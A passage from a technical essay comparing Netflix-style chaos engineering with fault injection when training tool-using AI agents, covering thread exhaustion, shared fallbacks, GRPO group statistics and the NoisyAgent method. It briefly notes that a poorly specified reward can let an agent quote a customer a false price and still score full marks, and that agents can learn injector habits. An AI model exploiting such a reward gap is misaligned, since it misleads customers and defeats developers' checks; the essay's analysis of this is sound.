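A shorter timeout helps by limiting how long a slow call can hold a thread. Suppose half of the 30 calls a second take 900 milliseconds and the rest are quick. The slow calls need 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 threads, so they fill the pool and Hystrix rejects quick calls too. With a timeout of 250 milliseconds, the slow calls occupy only 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 threads on average. The slow calls still end in a fallback, but the quick ones get through.

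The limit also depends on traffic. At 30 calls a second, ten threads run out when the delay reaches 333 milliseconds, and at 40 calls a second they run out at 250. ChAP runs its experiments in office hours, but people tend to watch films around dinner time. A service that copes with a 300-millisecond delay on a quiet morning could therefore fail that evening unless Netflix adds servers.

Engineers also can't always tell which of two faults is worse. An outright error returns immediately and frees the thread, while a slow call keeps the thread occupied. A service can therefore survive the complete loss of a dependency but fail when the same dependency becomes slow. Engineers still need to run Monocle's delay experiments after a service passes its outright-failure experiment, even though an outright failure sounds more severe.

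Engineers can learn more from a passed experiment by recording how close the service came to its limit. If a test at 300 milliseconds has no effect on viewers but keeps nine of ten threads busy, the thread count is a reason not to try 350, even though the result for viewers is reassuring. Netflix's engineers already have these figures, because Monocle displays the size of each thread pool and the number of active threads.

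### A fallback that everyone shares

Scope can have a limit too, especially when a fallback relies on another service. Suppose a service that chooses personalised films receives 50,000 requests a second. If it fails, its callers instead request a list of popular films from a smaller service, which normally receives 2,000 requests a second and can handle 3,000.

| Users whose personalised films fail | Extra requests per second | Total for the popular-films service |
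|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 500 | 2,500 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 52,000 |

An experiment on 1% of users passes easily. In a real outage, everyone needs the fallback, so the popular-films service receives 17 times as much traffic as it can handle and the fallback fails.

Sending the 1% to their own small cluster doesn't solve this, because ChAP shrinks the calling service to match its share of users but leaves the popular-films service at full size. According to the O'Reilly book, such concentrated experiments simulate a large-scale failure and should give engineers a high level of confidence. That is reasonable for the threads and memory inside the canary servers, but too optimistic for anything those servers share with the rest of the system.

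Amazon's outage of around 2001 happened this way, when every web server's cache failed and the servers all queried one database instead. Amazon's Jacob Gabrielson writes that simulating the cache failure wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it took failures on many machines to trigger it. But Amazon had good reason to expect trouble. It had added the caches because the database couldn't keep up with the website, where a single page might need delivery times for 25 or more products. Multiplying one server's queries by the number of servers would probably have been enough to show that the database couldn't handle the fallback.

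The same multiplication works for the popular films. If engineers measure 500 extra requests a second from 1% of users, they should expect about 50,000 from all users. From that estimate, they can tell that the fallback won't survive an outage, even though it passed the small experiment.

Multiplying a small experiment's result to predict a larger one's doesn't work when the system reacts to its own load. In the O'Reilly book's imaginary outage, a single customer's phone is out of range, and the app and the phone's operating system both queue the customer's repeated requests. When the signal returns, several hundred requests reach the same server together. This triggers an outage in which servers that fall back on their caches look idle, so the scaling rule removes some of them and overloads the rest.

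Each service responds sensibly, but customers who receive less personalised pages keep reloading them, and this retry storm overwhelms the few remaining servers. Another service has no fallback for the missing answers, and the whole site stalls.

An example with invented numbers shows why small experiments would miss this. Suppose 100 servers run at 50% of their processing capacity, a server answering from its cache runs at 10%, and the scaling rule removes servers when the average falls below 40%. Each server that switches to its cache lowers the average by 0.4 percentage points. The average is 49.6% with one server switched and exactly 40% with 25, so the removals start only when the 26th switches. Engineers could force one server to use its cache, then ten, then 20, and every experiment would pass.

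A poorly tuned setting can start such a chain even when no service is broken. In an example from Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, the setting controls how a service clears unused memory. Under heavy load, the clearing takes up so much processor time that requests slow down. More requests are then in progress at once, as Little's law predicts, and they need more memory, which leaves less for the cache. More requests miss the cache and go to the service behind it, which runs out of processing power or threads. An engineer who tested the setting under moderate load could easily find nothing wrong.

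### A fault that nobody injected

A team can raise an experiment's scope and intensity to the maximum and still miss the fault that causes the next outage. Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment that made calls to one service return errors, which the rest of the system handled gracefully. Yet Netflix had an incident when none of that service's servers were registered in Netflix's service discovery system, the directory callers use to look up the addresses of a service's servers.

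The service was unavailable in both cases, but in the experiment the calling code received an error that looked like the service's reply, while in the incident it had no server to call. The paper doesn't explain what happened next, but the missing address may have produced a type of error for which the code had no fallback. FIT can cause only one type of error at each injection point, so repeating the experiment on every Netflix user wouldn't have exposed the weakness.

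This incident counts against an argument in the O'Reilly book. The book says that if a system copes with the simulated failure of a service, it can also cope when the service has faulty code, is overloaded, has the wrong settings or is accidentally switched off, because all of these have the same result. The argument is often right, and it saves a lot of work because one experiment covers many causes. But an overloaded service may become slow instead of returning errors, and then it can exhaust its callers' threads. The book does add that engineers should sometimes inject the original cause, because teams are often surprised by which resources their services share.

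In practice, engineers tend to inject a narrow range of faults. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2025), in *Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, examined 1,275 public software projects that use chaos engineering tools and counted 2,410 faults in their code and settings:

| Kind of fault | Share of the faults counted |
|---|---:|
| Network faults | 45% |
| Shutting down a server or similar unit | 30% |
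| Using up a resource such as memory | 23% |
| Faults inside the application, such as an unhandled error | 3% |

A third of the projects belong to individuals and many are for teaching or learning, so companies may have a different mix. Still, a project can pass every experiment in the top three rows even if no one has checked how its own code handles an unexpected error.

Rare combinations are easy to miss for the same reason. Google describes a new feature that passed a thorough canary, but the canary didn't include one rare configuration keyword. A later configuration change used the keyword together with the feature. Engineers didn't consider the change risky, so they gave it a less stringent canary and then released it worldwide. Almost all of Google's externally facing systems began to crash and restart repeatedly. The engineer who had released the change noticed complaints about the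 internal network and reversed the change within five minutes, which Google attributes partly to luck. Some services took up to an hour to recover.

A passing result also goes out of date. Netflix's engineers change the live system every day, and the O'Reilly book warns that confidence in a result "decays with time". If engineers make 50 changes a day, each with a 1-in-5,000 chance of breaking a particular fallback, there is a 26% chance that at least one change has broken it after 30 days. A team that spends a month moving from 1% of users to 10% should repeat the 1% experiment before the larger one.

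### Evidence that the practice works

Netflix has good evidence that its experiments find weaknesses. The thread-pool problem and the others Monocle found were real defects in a system whose engineers already took reliability seriously.

It is much harder to say how many outages Netflix avoided. Basiri and colleagues write that the weaknesses could have led to outages, but they don't report how often Netflix failed before and after. Some of the weaknesses might never have caused an outage, and engineers might have found others without an experiment, as they did when they saw mismatched timeouts on Monocle's display.

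The literature reviews don't fill this gap. In their 2024 review, Owotogbe and colleagues say that practices such as starting small lead to faster recovery and less disruption, but they don't test this. The academic papers they found most often propose a new tool or technique, typically without full empirical validation, and articles by engineers increasingly describe their experience.

The review also lists metrics for evaluating chaos engineering, such as response times, error rates and recovery times. Most of these measure how a system behaves during an experiment. They can show that errors rose from 0.5% to 5% when a server failed, but a company also needs to know whether it has fewer or shorter outages a year later.

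Fossati and colleagues aimed to record which ideas practitioners consider important, and they acknowledge that what people report may differ from what they do. They discussed their findings with engineers at the chip company NXP Semiconductors, who agreed that experiments have to become more complex to match a real industrial system. Their agreement supports eventually testing complex faults, but it isn't evidence about how best to work up to them.

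Newer studies are broader but don't measure outcomes. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that public code can't show whether a tool made anyone's service more reliable, though they cite a set of 760 trials on cloud software in which injected delays exposed performance bottlenecks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a mapping study from November 2026, suggests that the problem extends beyond chaos engineering. It covers 281 studies of reliability, 35 of them on resilience testing and chaos engineering. Among the reliability studies whose type of evidence is clear, only 12% draw on live systems.

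No published study appears to compare teams that widen their experiments in stages with teams that go straight to large ones. The advice to start small rests on experience and on arguments about risk.

A fair comparison would be hard to run. Suppose 10% of services normally have a serious outage each year, and staged experiments would reduce that to 5%. The sample-size formula used earlier for groups of viewers gives about 430 services per group, and researchers would have to follow them all for a year. They would also have to persuade half the teams to begin with large experiments, which few companies would allow.

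The evidence of harm is anecdotal too. Google's database test is the clearest documented case of an experiment that caused an outage, and some of Netflix's experiments also spread further than planned. Google says most of its tests go as planned, but neither company gives a rate. Companies choose which failures to write about, so there may be many more harmful experiments than the published ones.

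Google's case also shows how engineers can misjudge an experiment's scope. The test involved one database in a hundred, but that fraction was a poor guide to how many people depended on the database.

### Why engineers take the next step anyway

Practitioners can accept most of this and still defend gradual widening. They need each step to limit the loss if they are wrong and to teach them something when it fails, even if passing a small experiment doesn't guarantee passing a larger one. The O'Reilly book argues that failures will happen whether or not anyone experiments, so it is better to face them in a controlled experiment than to wait for a large one.

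An example shows how much this can save. Suppose a service has a million users, and there is a 20% chance that its fallback has a serious weakness. Three-quarters of such weaknesses show up when the fault reaches 1% of users, half of the rest at 10%, and the others only when it reaches everyone. Engineers stop the experiment and repair the fallback as soon as they find a weakness.

| Plan | Users harmed, on average |
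|---|---:|
| Everyone at once | 200,000 |
| 1%, then everyone | 51,500 |
| 1%, then 10%, then everyone | 29,000 |

A pass at 1% lowers the chance of a hidden weakness from 20% to about 6%, which is useful but far from proof. Most of the remaining harm comes from the final step. The 10% step is worth taking because it catches half of the remaining weaknesses, with a tenth of the harm they would cause in the final step.

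How many users the 1% step spares depends on the kinds of weakness a system has. If no weakness showed up below 10% of users, that step would spare nobody and leave the engineers as uncertain as before. They might also take less care over the next step because the last one went well.

The O'Reilly authors also cite clinical trials as a precedent for careful experiments where lives are at stake. The comparison suits a single ChAP experiment, which has a control group and a rule for stopping early, but not the practice as a whole, since nobody has run a trial of gradual widening itself.

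The table also assumes that harm stays within the chosen group. That assumption failed at Google, and it would fail for the popular-films service too. At the 10% step, the service receives 7,000 requests a second but can handle only 3,000, so it may collapse for everyone who uses it, including people outside the experiment. Engineers who had measured its load at the 1% step could have predicted this, and would have added capacity or changed the fallback before going further.

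## Which parts of the practice carry over to agent training

Most parts of a chaos experiment have a rough equivalent when developers train an agent on faulty tools. The table pairs them.

| Chaos engineering | Agent training |
|---|---|
| Scope: the share of users who receive the fault | The share of perturbed rollouts |
| Intensity: the length of a delay, or outright failure | The rate, persistence and visibility of tool faults |
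| Baseline and canary groups | Clean and perturbed rollouts of the same tasks |
| Steady state, such as stream starts per second | The success rate on clean rollouts |
| Harm to customers | Lost skill and wasted computing time |
| Engineers repair the weakness | Training changes the agent |

The intensity of a tool fault has three parts: rate, persistence and visibility. Rate is the share of calls that go wrong, and persistence is how long the fault lasts. AgentChaos, which tampers with the replies an agent gets from its language model, offers four patterns: one failure, a burst of three, random failures on 30% of calls, and failure on every call. Visibility is how easily the agent can tell that something went wrong. A broken tool may return an error message or a false answer that looks normal.

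Developers need fault-free runs for comparison because agents are inconsistent even when every tool works. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 simulated tasks. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a run matched a fault-free one 59.6% of the time. Without the fault-free comparison, developers could blame the timeout for the entire 40% mismatch, when most of it was ordinary variation.

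The clean rollouts aren't as well protected as ChAP's baseline users, though. Both kinds of rollout update the same model, so any damage from the perturbed ones soon affects the clean ones too. Clean rollouts measure how well the current agent works without faults. To find out how well it would have worked if it had never trained on faults, developers need a second training run without them.

### Why training needs failures

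Chaos engineers try not to run experiments they expect to fail. When a prediction turns out wrong, people repair the system, and *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes rebuilding the system to resist the fault as part of the cycle. Training changes the agent based on how it responds to the fault, and failures are useful as long as there are successes to compare them with.

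GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, makes this requirement exact. Suppose each rollout passes or fails, and each of the G rollouts in a group passes independently with probability p. The chance that all of them pass is p^G, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^G. All other groups are mixed, so:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose an airline's search tool is down throughout a task, but a second tool can find the same flights. The agent usually gives up, trying the second tool in only 2% of rollouts. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance that the agent never tries it is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, so only 28% of groups contain a success to learn from. If the agent tried it in 30% of rollouts, over 99% of groups would contain both successes and failures.

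| Success rate per rollout | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% |

Faults can be too mild as well as too severe for GRPO training, because an agent that succeeds 98% of the time produces a mixed group, with both successes and failures, as rarely as one that succeeds 2% of the time. In a chaos experiment, developers learn something useful when a fault does no harm and when it breaks everything, but in GRPO both results waste computing time. At a success rate of 2%, developers need about 58 rollouts on average to get one mixed group of 16.

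This kind of waste is common even without injected faults. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on maths problems in groups of eight, and only 45.8% of the groups were mixed. Discarding the unmixed groups and sampling replacements raised accuracy from 37.7% to 38.5%, but the model had to generate 48% more groups per update. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models performed worse at the points in training when more problems had no successful rollouts (a correlation of −0.86). This correlation is suggestive, but a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

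The formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the formula's predictions with the measured share of wasted groups in a simulated training run, and the two match almost perfectly. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so developers shouldn't apply the formula to the average success rate. If half the tasks are impossible and the agent passes the other half 60% of the time, the average is 30%, but only about half the groups are mixed.

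A group with identical rewards can still change the model slightly, because GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model (*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, 2026). This penalty doesn't teach the agent anything about the fault. Partial credit can help more, because two failed rollouts may then earn different rewards. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it because 38% of the training tasks would otherwise have had no variation in reward.

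Developers can also supply successful recoveries. For *PALADIN* (2025), Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues injected failures into recorded attempts, had GPT-5 write the recoveries, and trained models to imitate more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. One model's recovery rate rose from 24% to 61%, and to 90% when it could also look up similar failures while working. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers, so these figures may not carry over to real tools. An agent can learn from such examples even if it would never have recovered by itself. But its mistakes change as it learns, so the recorded mistakes stop resembling its own. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) therefore simulates errors during training.

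### Recovery or luck

A mixed group isn't always useful. Suppose a task takes ten tool calls, the agent succeeds 98% of the time when every call works, and one failed call ruins the attempt.

| Share of calls that fail | Rollouts that succeed | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 98% | 28% |
| 1% | 89% | 86% |
| 10% | 34% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 3% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

A failure rate of 10% is less suitable than it looks, because this agent never recovers from a fault. It succeeds only when no fault occurs, so GRPO would reward luck. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, which strongly reinforces whatever the agent happened to do in that rollout.

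The agent can learn to recover from a fault only if it recovers in some rollouts and fails to in others. Developers can reduce the role of luck by making the same tool fail in every rollout in a group, as in the airline example.

Putting clean and perturbed rollouts in one group can cause the same problem. If all eight clean rollouts succeed and all eight perturbed ones fail, the group is mixed but contains no example of recovery. *Learning to Act under Noise* calculates advantages separately for the two kinds. The perturbed rollouts must then include both successes and failures, and with eight of them and a 2% success rate, the chance of that is 15%.

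### Learning the injector's habits

An agent that encounters thousands of artificial faults can learn how the fault injector behaves instead of how to deal with broken tools. If every fault disappears on the next call, the agent can succeed by retrying without reading the error. Each of Kraishan's faults occurs once, and later calls work normally. That is reasonable in a test of whether agents notice a fault, but an agent trained on such faults would learn that a retry always works.

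Random faults have a similar weakness. If each call fails independently 30% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 97% of the time. In real use, retrying won't fix an expired password. *ReliabilityBench* labels each type of fault by whether a retry can succeed, so a brief timeout counts as recoverable and a suspended account doesn't. Iannillo and colleagues include permanent, temporary and intermittent faults. An agent trained on a mixture like these would have to learn when to stop retrying.

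Some habits an agent learns in training are harder to spot. In *Bench2Robust*, a tool call that times out never takes effect, so it is always safe to repeat. A real booking system might book a flight and then lose the confirmation, and an agent trained on harmless timeouts could easily book the flight again.

One remedy is domain randomisation, a technique from robotics in which engineers vary the simulated world so widely that the real one is less likely to be unfamiliar. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to agents that use tools. Developers should still test the trained agent on kinds of fault it never met in training, since good results on familiar faults could come from either an ability to recover or habits learned for those faults.

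### Loud and silent faults

Kraishan calls a fault loud if the tool returns an error and quiet if it returns a believable wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with loud faults and 58.8% of trials with quiet ones. They reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable trials where nothing was wrong. The type of loud fault barely mattered, since the rates for a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed setting were within a percentage point of one another.

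Other tests had similar results. In *AgentCheck* (2026), agents passed about nine in ten tests where a tool failed to run properly, but only about half of those where it returned bad data. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) gave agents simple problems such as splitting a restaurant bill. The agents coped well when a tool returned obvious nonsense, but when its answer was only slightly wrong, they confidently gave a wrong answer in about half of the runs.

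If developers inject only error messages, the agent practises noticing faults it already notices. Silent faults are harder to learn from because, although the reward may show that an attempt failed, nothing in the text identifies which result was false. If the agent has no way to check the results, even careful reasoning will fail, and GRPO may discourage such reasoning. A useful silent fault leaves some evidence, such as a total that doesn't match the items on the bill.

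The reward also has to depend on the part of the task that the fault affects. In Kraishan's tests, corrupted values hardly changed the final state of the simulated systems, because a wrong value that an agent only reads affects what it tells the user rather than that state. If the reward depends only on whether the right booking is in the database, an agent can quote the customer a false price and still get the full reward.

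Kraishan instructed two related models to check each tool result, and it made no difference. Training might work better, but too many silent faults during training could make an agent distrust correct results, which agents already do sometimes. Clean rollouts give the agent practice in accepting correct results.

### Losing ordinary skill

ChAP sends users back to the original servers after an experiment, which ends most of the harm. But a training update stays in the model, so injecting faults during training can make an agent worse at tasks where every tool works.

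In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how tool failures during training affected a 3-billion-parameter model that planned trips. Each tool call in training had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool wasn't available. They then tested the model with working tools. Error rates of up to 5% had little effect on its final success rate, but at 10%, training became slower and less stable, and the success rate dropped significantly.

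The example plans that the model first learned from used about nine tool calls each, so at a 10% error rate, 61% of attempts would meet at least one error, compared with 37% at a 5% rate. Wu and colleagues think the errors left the agent with too few successful attempts to learn from. Difficult tasks seem to have the same effect. A model trained only on hard trips succeeded on 25.9% of the test, while one trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard trips succeeded on 49.9%.

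This result comes from one small model and one kind of error, so 5% can't be taken as a safe limit for agents in general. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the models with broken tools. The model trained at 10% might have become better at handling errors, and some developers would accept a small loss elsewhere in exchange for that.

Training on faults could also teach an agent to avoid its tools. Iannillo made some tools hang indefinitely and found that whenever an agent still answered correctly, it had worked out the answer itself without calling the blocked tool. That is fine for splitting a bill, but an agent that learned to do this could start guessing flight prices. An overall success rate might not reveal the habit, so developers should also track how often the agent uses its tools in rollouts without faults.

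### When the services are real

Most of this training happens in a sandbox, a simulated environment with no customers. Wu and colleagues used one with a local database of flights, hotels and restaurants, partly because outside services are slow and expensive. Developers can let thousands of rollouts fail in a sandbox and lose only computing time, so they have much less reason than Netflix to start small.

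If the agent trains against live services, blast radius has its original meaning again. A standard run in the same study goes through 1,000 tasks five times, with eight rollouts per task each time, for a total of 40,000 rollouts and roughly 360,000 tool calls. Suppose a similar run used a real booking system, and 1% of calls made a booking but lost the confirmation. An agent that retried each of those calls once would make 3,600 duplicate bookings.

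Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured this kind of damage on a controlled database. In 200 trials that involved crashes or repeated requests, simpler set-ups repeated an action 117 times, while a set-up with full safeguards never did. The safeguarded set-up recorded each action before sending it, gave the action a unique identity so the database could ignore a repeat, and, after a crash, checked what had happened. It also ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest set-up, a considerable slowdown for a long training run.

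The share of perturbed rollouts is a poor measure of scope in this setting, because an unperturbed rollout can also make an unwanted booking or overload a service. Developers need to limit the accounts and records that any rollout can change, and the total traffic from all rollouts.

### Who has applied chaos engineering to agents

Several projects explicitly apply chaos engineering to language-model agents, mainly for testing. *ReliabilityBench* claims to be the first to do so systematically, but *ChaosLLM* appeared in 2025 and tested three OpenAI models in 225 runs, with each fault lasting the whole run. In *ReliabilityBench*, the fault rate can be set as high as 30%, but the experiments compare only zero with a medium setting of 15–20%, so the results don't show where performance begins to fall.

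AgentChaos tests how five agent systems on four language models handle faults. A system's design mattered more than its model. On one programming test, faults lowered the score of a system that works in fixed stages by 49 percentage points, and that of a system that repeatedly revises its work by 18. Replies cut off partway did the most damage because the agents often treated them as complete.

Work on teams of agents also focuses on testing, or on repair while the team is running. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes a doctoral project to test, in isolated environments, how such teams handle failed agents and lost messages. It has no results for agents yet. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) shut down agents at random and garbled their instructions and messages. Their system replaces an agent that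 stops responding or keeps producing poor work. With all three kinds of fault, it completed 66% of one set of programming tasks, compared with 26% for the next-best system, but the underlying language model never changed.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises companies to run fault-injection experiments on their agents at least monthly and to write down in advance what counts as acceptable. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) comes a little closer to training. It describes a system that breaks part of a computer cluster, scores the agent's response, and stores the result for the agent to look up at the next incident, but doesn't change the agent's model.

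None of these projects trains a model on the faults it injects. Developers who train on injected faults tend to draw on other fields. *AgentRobustBench* cites robotics, and *Learning to Act under Noise* cites earlier work on reinforcement learning with random disturbances.

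## Raising fault levels as the agent improves

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen et al., May 2026) presents NoisyAgent, the training method that most resembles a staged chaos experiment. Training begins without faults. The developers then add faults to some of the agent's attempts. Each time the agent does nearly as well with faults as without, they add faults to more attempts and make the faults worse.

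### How NoisyAgent works

A separate language model supplies the faults. It changes some tool results while the agent is working, by returning an error, cutting the result short, inserting false information or adding useless detail. NoisyAgent also changes how the simulated customer behaves. The customer may be vague, change their mind or ramble, but their underlying goal stays the same, so the task remains possible.

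For each task, the agent makes a group of rollouts, some clean and some perturbed. The paper's main text puts the group size at 64 and its appendix at 32. Calculating advantages separately for the clean and perturbed rollouts changes what the agent learns from each. Suppose six of eight clean rollouts succeed, but only two of eight perturbed ones do:

| Rollout | Advantage if all 16 are pooled | Advantage if the two kinds are separate |
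|---|---:|---:|
| Clean, succeeds | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Clean, fails | −1.00 | −1.73 |
| Perturbed, succeeds | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Perturbed, fails | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In the pooled group, recovering from a fault gets the same advantage as succeeding without one. With separate groups, recovering gets three times the advantage of succeeding without a fault, and failing with working tools gets the largest penalty.

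The gate depends on the success gap, which Chen and colleagues measure for each type of noise. If the agent succeeds in 60% of clean rollouts and 52% of perturbed ones, the gap is 0.08 and the noise stays at its current level. If the perturbed figure rises to 56%, the gap falls to 0.04, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the developers raise both the share of perturbed rollouts and the difficulty of the noise. For tools, difficulty means how often results go wrong. The share of perturbed rollouts never exceeds 50%.

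Scope and intensity therefore rise together, which goes against the usual advice in chaos engineering. If progress stalls, the developers can't tell whether scope or intensity is responsible. Training also starts with no perturbed rollouts, so there is no gap to measure at first, and the paper doesn't explain what triggers the first increase.

### What the agent gained

Chen and colleagues trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and compared NoisyAgent with three methods that inject no noise. One of these is GSPO, the variant of GRPO on which NoisyAgent is built. The tests cover customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, as well as food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. The table gives the average success rate across these six areas, and "ordinary training" in it means GSPO.

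| Model | Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 8 billion | None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| 8 billion | Ordinary | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| 8 billion | NoisyAgent | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| 32 billion | None | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| 32 billion | Ordinary | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| 32 billion | NoisyAgent | 32.1% | 37.7% |

NoisyAgent beat ordinary training in all six areas, for both models, with and without noise. However, ordinary training accounts for about two-thirds of the smaller model's total improvement on the noisy test. An agent that gets better at booking flights will book more of them even when its tools malfunction.

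Ordinary training didn't make the agent less sensitive to noise. It widened the smaller model's average success gap from about 4.5 points to 6.5, and NoisyAgent brought the gap back to about 4. But the gap varied widely across tasks. In the shop tasks, the smaller model still lost 11 points to noise after NoisyAgent training, more than twice what the gate allows.

The noisy test probably overstates how well the method works. Some of the same researchers built it, and its categories of noise nearly match the ones in training, so the agent may have learned patterns specific to the injector. According to the appendix, training also used tasks from the same two benchmarks as the tests. The competing methods trained on those tasks too, so the comparison is fair, but the scores may not carry over to unfamiliar work.

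There is some evidence that the gains from training with faults don't carry over to other tasks. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, trained their own copy of the smaller NoisyAgent model and tested it on other benchmarks. It scored 65.4% on one set of simple tool calls, compared with 90.2% for the untrained model. They did not publish a score for a model trained on the same tasks without noise, so the drop may come from the narrow range of training tasks rather than the faults.

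The agent shows little sign of having learned to avoid its tools. In the shop tasks, NoisyAgent's smaller model made 11.4 tool calls per attempt under noise, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training. With working tools, the reduction was much smaller, from 7.4 to 6.7. The agent seems mostly to have dropped the extra calls that noise causes. It also wrote about twice as much text, which Chen and colleagues interpret as clearer communication with the customer.

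Chen and colleagues describe one task in which a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. The untrained model finds both orders and gets the customer's confirmation, but then recommends desk lamps and never processes the return. They found that the untrained model similarly gathered the right information but failed to act on it in 78% of the 23 shop tasks where it failed under noise and NoisyAgent succeeded. Ordinary training might also have prevented some of these failures.

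### Does the schedule matter?

Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time, using the smaller model on the delivery tasks.

| Version | Noisy test | Successes in 400 attempts | Clean test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 21.50% | 86 | 22.25% |
| Noise at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 80 | 21.50% |
| No injected noise | 16.00% | 64 | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 53 | 14.75% |
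| No training | 11.75% | 47 | 13.75% |

The paper doesn't give the number of delivery tasks, but the scores are consistent with 100 tasks and four attempts at each, or 400 attempts per version. Every success rate is a multiple of 0.25 percentage points, and the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts is always a whole percentage.

Raising the difficulty in steps therefore produced six more successes in 400 attempts than keeping it fixed. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of this 1.5-point difference would be about 2.9 points, nearly twice the difference itself.

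The attempts aren't independent, because the agent tends to succeed or fail repeatedly at the same task. The full method solved 34% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. It would have solved about 62% if every attempt had the same 21.5% chance of success. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such clustering, the intracluster correlation is about 0.63. The design effect is then 1 + 3 × 0.63 ≈ 2.9, which raises the standard error to about 4.9 points.

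However, both versions attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard task would lower both scores. If exactly the same tasks were hard for both, the standard error would be only about 1.7 points. The true figure should lie between 1.7 and 4.9, depending on how closely the two versions' results agree.

Even at 1.7, a difference would need to exceed about 3.4 points to pass the usual 5% test, so the schedule's 1.5-point difference can't be distinguished from chance. Reliably detecting a real effect of that size would take over 1,000 tasks with four attempts each, even on the most favourable assumption.

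Putting noise in every rollout did much clearer damage. It lowered the noisy score by 8.25 points, which is between 1.8 and 5 standard errors, and the clean score by 7.5. The resulting agent did worse than one never trained on noise, even on the noisy test, and barely better than an untrained one. Keeping some rollouts clean appears to matter far more than raising the difficulty in steps.

These standard errors cover only variation in testing. The four attempts per task come from one trained model, so they don't measure how much the score would change if the researchers repeated the training. Two training runs of the same method could easily differ by a point or two.

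The versions also differ in more ways than their labels suggest. The version in which every rollout is noisy has no clean rollouts from which to calculate the success gap, so it loses the gate and the schedule can't work as described. It also has at least twice the share of perturbed rollouts. The paper doesn't specify which level the fixed-difficulty version uses. This matters because a schedule might have a clear advantage over constant severe noise and none over constant mild noise.

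Chen and colleagues say that noise in every rollout destabilises training, but it isn't obvious why it did so much harm. The untrained model succeeded in 11.75% of noisy delivery attempts and 13.75% of clean ones, so noise at the test's level would hardly have made successes rarer. The noise in training may have been harsher, in which case a shortage of successes could explain the harm. The agent may also need clean rollouts to learn how a task normally goes before it can recognise that something has gone wrong.

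NoisyAgent improved the smaller model's results on delivery tasks by 5.5 points over ordinary training, one of that model's two largest gains. The gain on in-store tasks was only 1.25 points, which leaves little room for any single part of the method to make a difference.

### The same schedule on a larger model

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar schedule for a model with 560 billion parameters. Training starts with mild noise, which the developers make harder and more varied as the gap between the model's performance with and without noise narrows. The report doesn't give a threshold for this gap.

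| Test | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delivery, in-store and travel tasks, clean | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| The same tasks with noise | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| Customer service, clean | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| Customer service with noise | 62.2% | 67.1% |

As in NoisyAgent, the gain is clear under noise and slight without it. But this isn't independent confirmation, since several of NoisyAgent's authors work at Meituan. The report supports training on faults, and shows that a very large model can be trained this way without losing ordinary skill. It has no version trained with constant noise, so it can't show that the stages helped.

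Even a large model trained with noise lost 21 points on customer service when the test was noisy.

### Fixed failure rates

In their March 2026 study of a travel planner, Wu and colleagues kept the failure rate constant throughout training. They found harm to performance with working tools at a 10% failure rate but not at 5%.

This 5% is a share of tool calls, while NoisyAgent's 50% cap is a share of rollouts, so the two aren't comparable. Each attempt made about nine calls, which means the damage appeared once fewer than half of the attempts were error-free. That fits the harm NoisyAgent's developers saw when they removed clean rollouts, but two studies with different faults and tasks can't establish a threshold.

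The wording of the fault message may also have contributed. The agent read that the tool was unavailable, but the next call would usually have worked, so an agent that believed the message would have stopped using a working tool. In a real outage, the same reaction could be correct.

The study offers some support for starting with a low failure rate, since mild faults did no visible harm. It doesn't show what would have happened if the rate had started at 1% and risen to 10%. An agent that had already learned to handle a few errors might have coped with a rate that hurt an agent exposed to it from the start.

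### Starting at the maximum

The best evidence for raising difficulty gradually comes from training without tool faults. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (April 2026), Tang, Huang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate tasks, simulate the customer and the tools, and grade the results. They trained another copy of the same model in this simulation.

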